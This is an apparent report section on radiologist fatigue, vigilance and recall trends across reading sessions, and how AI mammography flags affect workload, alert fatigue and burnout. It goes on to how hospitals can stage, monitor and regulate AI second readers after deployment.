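Tiredness builds up over hours of work or a night without sleep. It should make a reader worse at telling disease from normal tissue, so misses and false alarms can both increase. The vigilance decrement, a decline in attention, sets in much sooner. In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). This effect should cause more misses late in a session, and a short break should help. The prevalence effect depends on how often readers see disease, not on how long they have been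 reading. People who rarely see a target become more inclined to decide that it isn't there, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

### Errors over a shift

Anika Patel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona studied 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 radiologists in advanced training read outside normal hours. Senior radiologists then checked every scan and found clinically important errors in 2.0% of daytime readings and 3.0% of night-time readings (*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, 2020).

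The hours already worked may matter as much as the time of night. Yee, in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, reports error rates of 1.1% in the morning, 2.6% in the afternoon, 2.5% in the evening and 3.7% after midnight. The error rate therefore rose in the second half of both the day and night assignments, and the afternoon was no safer than the evening. Workload probably doesn't explain the night-time errors, because the work was less intense at night, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*. But patients scanned at 3 a.m. may be sicker and their scans harder to read.

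Larger studies also link errors to long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of 2.9 million examinations, in which longer shifts and higher workloads were associated with more major discrepancies. It also cites a study of trainees working shifts of more than ten hours, whose major discrepancy rate was 2% in the last two hours and 1% before that. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites smaller increases overnight, from 0.13% by day to 0.14% for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and from 0.15% to 0.23% for MRI and CT angiography.

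Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues studied errors in reading brain and spine scans, using a quality-assurance database covering 564 patients. Yee reports in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* that the odds of an error were 1.27 times as high on shifts with more scans and 1.69 times as high at weekends. The headline reverses cause and effect, since a mistake in a report can hardly increase the number of scans on the same shift. Longer reading times were also associated with errors (odds ratio 1.18), probably because difficult scans take longer to read.

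Night work doesn't always bring more errors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where emergency reports needed correction slightly less often at night, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and gives staff 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after. The lighter load or the rest could explain the result.

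### Recalls later in the day

Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared recall rates by time of day for more than 40,000 tomosynthesis examinations and 57,000 ordinary mammograms in Rhode Island. Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recall after tomosynthesis rose 11.5% each hour, according to RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*. If such a reader recalled 9% of women at 9 a.m., this trend would raise the rate to about 13% by 1 p.m. More experienced radiologists showed no increase with either kind of image.

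A study of more than 35,000 prostate MRI readings by 26 radiologists in New York also found slightly higher suspicion scores late in the day, according to Radiology Business' *‘Hungry judge effect’*. A higher score isn't necessarily an error, but both studies suggest that some readers become more cautious as the day goes on.

### The trial that reversed the reading order

Readers become less likely to recall women as they work through a session of mammograms. The best evidence is *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), a trial of 1.19 million women at 46 English centres. The team randomised 37,724 batches of mammograms. In the control group, both readers went through a batch in the same order, so any loss of attention would affect both of them on the same women. In the other group, they worked in opposite orders, so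 that one reader would be fresh for the women the other read when tired.

Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which rules out the gain of one cancer per 2,000 women that the trial was designed to detect. Many second readers could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems concealed that decision.

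The reversal probably failed because readers' attention had not declined much. Over the course of 40 cases, the average first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the number of cancers that reader found stayed about the same. Cancer detection was also no lower later in the day. In the trial's two groups combined, the detection rate was 0.85% whether both readers were on their first batch of the day or both were on a later one, although the time of reading was not randomised.

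In their 2024 analysis of the same data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed readers for up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. They counted both cancers found at screening and those diagnosed in the next three years. Sensitivity did not fall significantly, while the recall rate dropped from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average reading time from 74 to 55 seconds. After a break, readers slowed down and recalled more often, though not to the same extent as at the start of a working day.

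Norwegian data are a little less reassuring. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth case in a session to 85.9% at the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had found it, so it left out interval cancers. Staff also seem to have sometimes moved suspicious cases to the front of the queue. The analysis therefore excluded the first three cases in each session, but some bias may remain.

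### Why the results differ

A change in readers' threshold for recall explains the mammography results better than a loss of skill does. Readers start a session willing to recall women for faint signs and become stricter after a run of normal cases, much as expected from the prevalence effect. Whether this leads them to miss cancers depends on their starting threshold. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold that nearly all the recalls they stop making would have been false alarms. Norwegian readers may have less room to become stricter without missing cancers, and they also read faster.

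Whether sensitivity falls during a reading session also depends on the type of image. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six laboratory studies in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. According to Backmann and colleagues, sensitivity fell over sessions of 60 to 100 chest X-rays, bone X-rays or chest CT scans, but not over sessions of 27 to 50 mammograms.

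This is consistent with the CT studies. Screening readers look for one disease, take as long as they like over each image and choose their own breaks, whereas a radiologist covering emergencies at 4 a.m. has to look for many diseases and can't stop when tired. The English trial tested the order of reading, not the effect of being awake all night, so it doesn't show that a reader is safe in the eleventh hour of a shift.

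### Fewer easy cases

AI changes these conditions when it removes easy cases. In MASAI, mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 7 made up 76% of examinations but contained only 2% of the cancers found. Removing them would raise cancer prevalence in the remaining examinations from about 6 to 25 per 1,000. The prevalence effect suggests that readers would then miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women. This may partly explain why recalls rose in the Spanish AITIC trial, although readers there also saw AI marks.

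Cases not tagged normal also take longer to read. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues recorded median reading times of 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety-net group. The average was 39 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others.

In PRAIM's AI group, 59% of examinations were tagged normal. Removing them would save only about 46% of reading time, because the remaining examinations took longer to read. Radiologists would read 54 examinations an hour instead of 71. A manager who plans staffing by the number of examinations would overestimate the saving. These times are only a rough guide, because the radiologists could see the tag and may have read tagged examinations faster as a result.

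Reading times alone are not enough to tell whether an hour of harder cases is more tiring. Parikh and Lexa (2026) argue in *Radiologist burnout* that it could be, and that normal cases help radiologists recalibrate their sense of normal anatomy. This is plausible, but the review includes no measurements to support it.

Marks can add time as well. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that ordinary mammograms in an Oslo trial took longer to read with older computer-aided detection, with median times of 28 seconds instead of 25 for clearly normal cases and 106 instead of 88 for cancers. The extra time may shrink with practice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu reports that across 185,044 chest CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, AI added 0.9 minutes per report overall but was saving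 time at one of the hospitals by the second year.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts with little or no checking after too many false ones. Some scepticism is reasonable, because the PPV of past flags is a reader's best starting estimate of the chance that the next one is correct. About one in 11 of PRAIM's safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 122 of GEMINI's flags.

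Suppose a reader sees a feature in a flagged spot that is five times as common in cancers as in false flags. That feature would raise the odds of cancer from 1:10 to 1:2 (a 33% probability) in PRAIM, and from 1:121 to about 1:24 (4%) in GEMINI. A reader willing to accept up to 12 false recalls for each cancer would recall the woman in PRAIM but not the one in GEMINI, even though the spots looked the same.

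If readers stop looking at the images, they judge every case by the past PPV alone and dismiss true flags along with false ones. Long runs of false flags encourage this. A reviewer has a 44% chance of seeing no cancer in 100 flags at GEMINI's rate, compared with less than one in 10,000 at PRAIM's.

The next table shows how the operating point affects reading pace. The stricter setting flags 0.6% of readings, roughly PRAIM's rate, and one flag in 11 marks a cancer. The looser setting flags 12%, like GEMINI, and one flag in 122 marks a cancer. An ordinary reading takes 50 seconds, and each flag adds a minute.

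| Per hour of work | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read | 71 | 63 |
| Flags | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Minutes spent on flags | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Average hours between true flags | 26 | 16 |

The two studies used different software at different stages of reading, so the table can't show which setting is better. But readers would have different experiences with them. A flag appears about once every two and a half hours at the stricter setting and every eight minutes at the looser one. At the looser setting, a reader sees one true flag every two working days.

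The looser setting finds about 1.0 cancers per 1,000 readings, against 0.5 for the stricter one. That advantage would disappear if the constant flags led readers to dismiss another 45% of the true flags. But readers do not always become more dismissive with time. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, the rejection rate for lung-clot flags fell.

### Whether AI helps tired readers most

Software doesn't get tired, so it can catch the extra mistakes a tired reader makes. But checking a flag takes effort, and a tired reader may more readily accept false flags or dismiss true ones. In the Nottingham study, even experienced readers missed more cancers when the software marked nothing, and tiredness could make that worse.

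There is little direct evidence that AI offsets fatigue. The prostate MRI researchers only suggest that it might. Liu's analysis excluded night shifts, so it can't show how AI affects people who work them. For screening, the evidence on reading sessions even suggests that AI might be most useful at the start of a session, when readers raise the most false alarms.

A hospital could test whether the benefit of AI flags changes during a shift by randomising whole shifts to show or hide them, with the software running in shadow mode when they are hidden. Each radiologist would work under both conditions, and senior radiologists would review every scan without knowing which condition applied. The main result would be the difference in the flags' benefit between the first and second half of a shift. The team should count the false flags that radiologists accept as well as the findings they miss.

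Such a trial would have to be large. The Mayo Clinic's night-time error rates were 2.5% in the first half of the shift and 3.7% in the second. If AI prevented a third of the errors in the second half and none in the first, a trial would need about 22,000 scans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it prevented a third of the errors in both halves, tired readers in the second half would still gain more, with 12 errors avoided per 1,000 scans instead of eight, but confirming that would take nearly 200,000 scans. Allowing for differences between readers would raise both totals.

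### AI and burnout

Fatigue over months or years can become burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment from work. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. After the groups were weighted to make them comparable, 40.9% of radiologists who regularly used AI met the definition of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The reported odds ratio was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). This is higher than the roughly 1.10 implied by the two percentages, probably because it comes from a model with further adjustments.

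The link between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists who used AI all the time and those with a low opinion of it. That pattern is consistent with unwanted software adding strain, but it doesn't prove it. Before weighting, AI users read a median of 131 images a day and non-users 100, and the weighting may not have removed every difference in workload. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so exhausted radiologists may have turned to AI for help. Participants reported their own AI use, and the most burned-out people may not have replied.

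Parikh and Lexa report that a second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. This could be because people who disliked the software had stopped using it. Parikh and Lexa conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI reduces burnout. They also say that some radiologists now write a justification in the report whenever they disagree with a false AI flag. A hospital could save them time by letting them select a reason with one click instead.

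### Scheduling second looks

Screening flags that can wait are better reviewed in batches than mixed into ordinary reading. Mixing them makes the reviewer keep switching between ordinary cases, where cancer is rare, and flags, where it may be rarer or more common. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches reduced recalls without reducing cancer detection. No study in this report compares batched with interleaved AI flags, so this advice is a judgement. It doesn't apply to emergency flags or safety-net alerts, which can't wait.

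The review needs its own time in the rota, or staff will squeeze it in between other tasks. In the earlier example of a service that screens 33,000 women a year, the looser setting produced 4,035 flags, or about 78 a week. At 32 seconds each, they take one reviewer only about 41 minutes a week, which fits into three 15-minute sessions. Short sessions also limit how many false flags a reviewer sees at one sitting.

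Advice on the length of ordinary reading sessions varies. Older European guidance implied a limit of about 120 mammograms, based mainly on expert opinion. In 2016 the English team suggested batches of up to 60, and in 2024 it suggested sessions of up to 200, with breaks when readers want them. Once AI removes easy cases, a limit in minutes makes more sense because the remaining cases take longer to read. At PRAIM's average times, a set of 200 mammograms takes 2.8 hours if it includes cases the AI tagged as normal and 3.7 hours if it doesn't. Tomosynthesis needs a separate limit, since readers took an average of 112 minutes to read 40 examinations in *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*.

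Reviewers should not do non-urgent second looks at the end of a long shift. The CT studies found the most errors then, and a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag may be the last person to look at that image before the next screening round. A reasonable rule is to stop sending non-urgent flags to anyone who is in the last two hours of a shift or has worked for ten hours, and to hold the patient's result until a rested colleague can review the case.

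## Monitoring the system after launch

An AI second reader that did well in a trial may do worse in a particular hospital, or deteriorate there over time. The hospital's scanners may differ from those in the trial, an update may change the scores, or some images may never reach the software. A hospital can catch many of these problems early by introducing the system in stages and tracking a few numbers afterwards.

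### Four stages

The conditions below are suggestions for a screening programme that reviews AI flags after double reading. The programme should write down its own limits before it starts.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Local shadow run | The software runs in shadow mode on the hospital's own cases | Nearly all examinations within the software's permitted use return a result, and staff can explain the failures |
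| Threshold setting | The team chooses an operating point from local cases, separately for each type of scanner if necessary | On new cases, the flag rate stays within the agreed limit, and the software still flags most known local cancers |
| Limited live use | One site acts on the flags, and people still do all their usual reading | Reviewers finish before results go out, and the PPV of the extra recalls is close to the site's usual PPV |
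| Full use | All sites act on the flags | No further stage, but the team goes back one if a measure leaves its limits |

Kelly and colleagues needed the second stage when they ran Google's software silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had set the operating point using mammograms from about 2016. After two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team's rule allowed the software's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by at most two percentage points and required predicted arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number.

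A stricter operating point lowered the software's recall rate to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, compared with 4.7% for first readers at both. The first service just met the two-point limit, but the second exceeded it by more than three points, so by the team's own rule the software was not ready for live use there. A recall limit controls how many women the software flags but not whether it flags the women who have cancer, so the table also includes a check on known cancers.

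A shadow run can expose a broken connection or a badly chosen threshold, but it is a weak test of sensitivity. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) describe an eight-month shadow run of Mia in South Birmingham in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*. Human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer. With only 78 cancers, a measured sensitivity of about 85% would have a margin of error of eight percentage points either way.

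The hospital also has to check that the AI result can reach the people who need it. Eight of the nine British services that Kelly's team asked relied on paper to move cases from one reader to the next, and the national screening software had no automatic way to receive an AI result.

### What went wrong in GEMINI

In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study in which extra reads found 11 cancers, more than a third of eligible women never had an AI result. The software did not receive the images of 4,992 women (29.1%). De Vries and colleagues traced this to an old coding error that timed out the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those received, fell outside the software's permitted use because they did not have exactly one of each of the four standard views.

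The timeout probably didn't bias the study, because double reading found cancer at almost the same rate in affected and unaffected women (10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000). But the affected women missed the extra check. At the rate GEMINI found additional cancers, the check might have found four or five more among them.

This kind of failure is easy to overlook when AI works as a safety net, because an examination the software never received has no flag, just like one it passed. The system should therefore label unprocessed examinations, and staff should check every day that the number of AI results matches the number of women screened. Exclusions also need monitoring because they repeatedly affect the same women, such as those with implants or those who need extra views. A gain averaged over processed cases therefore overstates the benefit to everyone screened.

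Mia also flagged more women than expected, 14.6% instead of the 13.0% in earlier data from the same centre. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the cause was natural variation or a software change on the mammography machines before the study. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because a gap this large among 10,889 women would arise less than once in 100,000 studies if the true rate were still 13.0%. However, the women may have differed from those in the earlier data. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the software first, but time and governance constraints prevented it.

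The rise added about 170 flags, which would take reviewers roughly an hour and a half at GEMINI's pace. A fall of the same size could do more harm and attract less attention, because reviewers rarely complain about having too few flags.

### What to track

| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of examinations processed | A broken connection, or more patients outside the permitted use |
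| Flag rate | A change in the software, the scanners or the patients |
| Share of flags accepted, by reader | Over-reliance, alert fatigue or a real change in the quality of flags |
| Confirmed findings per flag | Less accurate flags, or reviewers dismissing correct ones |
| Time from scan to completed review | Too few reviewers, or flags waiting in the wrong queue |
| Disease diagnosed later | Findings that the whole process missed |
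| The same measures by patient group and scanner | A problem that the average hides |

Time to review depends mostly on people. In Kelly's silent run, the AI result was ready a median of 18 minutes after the mammogram, but the first human reading came two days later.

Later diagnoses are the most important measure and the hardest to collect. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could lack records of some interval cancers, so they used national records to correct the numbers. A programme that relies on its own files may underestimate how many cancers it misses.

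Results by patient group take the longest to collect. Kelly's team estimates that a fair comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which it equates to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. For an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the women screened, the programme would have to screen at least 375,000 women. The service in the earlier example, with 33,000 screens a year, would need over 11 years to do this, so several services would need to pool their data. Flag rates and processing rates by group are available much sooner, and a large difference between groups in either is a good reason to investigate.

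### Which measures warn soonest

The number of screens needed to notice a change from a known rate *p*₀ to a new rate *p*₁ is approximately:

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a rise in the flag rate from 13.0% to 14.6%, the formula gives (0.659 + 0.297)² / 0.016², or about 3,600 screens. The table applies it to other measures, using GEMINI's results as the starting rates for the two measures per flag:

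| Change | Screens needed | Time at 33,000 screens a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share processed falls from 90% to 85% | 320 | 4 days |
| Flag rate rises from 13.0% to 14.6% | 3,600 | 6 weeks |
| Recalls per 100 flags halve, from 4.1 to 2.0 | 5,000 | 8 weeks |
| Cancers per 1,000 flags halve, from 8.2 to 4.1 | 26,000 | 9 months |
| Cancers per 1,000 screens fall by 10%, from 8.0 to 7.2 | 94,000 | Nearly 3 years |

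Detecting the fall in cancers takes 26 times as many screens as detecting the rise in flags, mainly because flags are 16 times as common as cancers. A programme that monitors only its cancer detection rate could therefore run faulty software for years before discovering the fault. The flag rate can't replace the cancer detection rate, however, because it may change harmlessly when more women attend for the first time, and it may stay constant while the software flags the wrong women.

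The formula assumes a single test against a baseline known exactly. If the baseline comes from a sample no larger than the new one, each sample needs about twice as many screens. Repeated testing causes more trouble, because a team that tests the flag rate every week at the 5% level will get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing has changed.

A common remedy is to investigate only when the flag rate moves more than three standard errors from the baseline. For a week of 635 screens, that means a rate below 9% or above 17%, so a weekly check catches sudden faults. Over a quarter, the limits narrow to about 11.9% and 14.1%, so a quarterly check would probably catch a lasting rise to 14.6%.

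### New scanners and software updates

Replacing a scanner can change the flag rate even if the AI stays the same. In Kelly's retrospective data, the software recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) used 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices to compare one general threshold with a separate threshold for each device.

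Separate thresholds are sensible, but the Swiss study had only 130 cancers to set them with. It also used the Youden index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, this means one missed cancer counts the same as 124 false alarms. A screening programme should instead set its thresholds by the number of false recalls it has decided to accept for each extra cancer detected.

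An update to the AI can improve one function and make another worse. In *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, Carey describes a Cleveland hospital that used software to measure calcium in the heart's arteries on lung-screening CT scans. When the manufacturer replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4, the hospital's researchers ran both on scans from 110 patients. The new version found eight of ten stents, while the old one had found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 453 to 289, and 18 patients moved from the moderate to the minimal category.

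The radiologists preferred the old version in most cases, but the study had no independent measurement to show which scores were right. Reverting to the old version was not automatic. A hospital should therefore ask for advance notice of updates and a way to undo them, and run both versions on a fixed set of local cases before it switches.

A fixed set of test images can't detect a change in the scanners, because its images came from the old scanners. De Vries and colleagues suggest scanning realistic artificial breasts, called phantoms, before and after a change.

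### Why reader agreement is a poor test of the AI

Outcomes take years to arrive, so a hospital may be tempted to judge the software by how often readers agree with it. Readers who defer to the AI will then make it look accurate. In this invented example, an update makes the software worse just as readers stop looking for cancers it hasn't flagged:

| Per 1,000 women | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
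| Cancers present | 10 | 10 |
| Cancers the AI flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Cancers the readers found | 10 | 6 |
| AI's apparent sensitivity | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The apparent sensitivity rises to 100% because nobody has yet found the other four cancers. False flags can also go uncounted, because a reader who accepts every flag without checking leaves no record that any were wrong.

Blind re-reads give a more independent check. A second person reads a random sample of finished cases, including unflagged ones, without seeing the AI output or the original decision. A quarterly sample of 300 could include 100 flagged cases, 100 that scored just below the operating point and 100 from the rest. At 50 seconds each, reading them would take about four hours. The team then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

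If re-readers find no missed disease in 300 randomly chosen unflagged cases, the true rate of misses is probably below 1%. That is useful for a department looking for common fractures, but not for breast screening, where misses are much rarer.

In screening, re-reading mammograms without the AI can still show whether readers have become too dependent on it. If the re-readers want to recall many more of the unflagged women than the original readers did, the original readers may be trusting the absence of a flag too much. The re-readers must not be people who routinely rely on the same software. The team can also mix in earlier mammograms from women who later had interval cancers, leaving them unlabelled to reduce the effect of hindsight. The support for these audits comes more from reasoning than from trials.

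### What the law requires

American device law puts most duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, listing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. It can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application, as happened in Cleveland. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new application. Federal mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, but hospitals appear to have no general federal duty to oversee AI devices.

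The EU's AI Act does create such a duty, though not yet for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the timetable:

| Date | What applies to AI in medical devices |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Manufacturers and hospitals must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI; since July 2026 the law says they need not guarantee any particular level |
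| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where equivalent device law can limit some of the Act's requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk systems begin, including human oversight |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

From August 2028, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals will also have to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents immediately, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Screening programmes should keep the logs much longer, because an interval cancer may appear up to three years after the mammogram.

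The people who monitor the system need the authority to act as much as they need training. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight creates an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. For software that detects brain haemorrhage, they suggest that a senior radiologist audit decisions and a clinical safety officer watch for drift. Each would need the power to have the software corrected or switched off.

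Many products will be exempt from these duties for some time. If a manufacturer puts a model on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date, though a 2030 deadline still applies for public authorities. The same exemption covers new copies of the model. After a significant change, the model must meet the full requirements, including a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets EU rules.

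The duties may also change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The German Medical Association (2026) doubts that this would protect patients as well as the AI Act does, because the Act gives explicit duties to the organisations that use AI.

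On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. It would also let manufacturers make some updates without repeating the full conformity assessment. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the Cleveland update shows why an outside test can be useful. The committee's position is not law, so the 2028 date remains in place for now.
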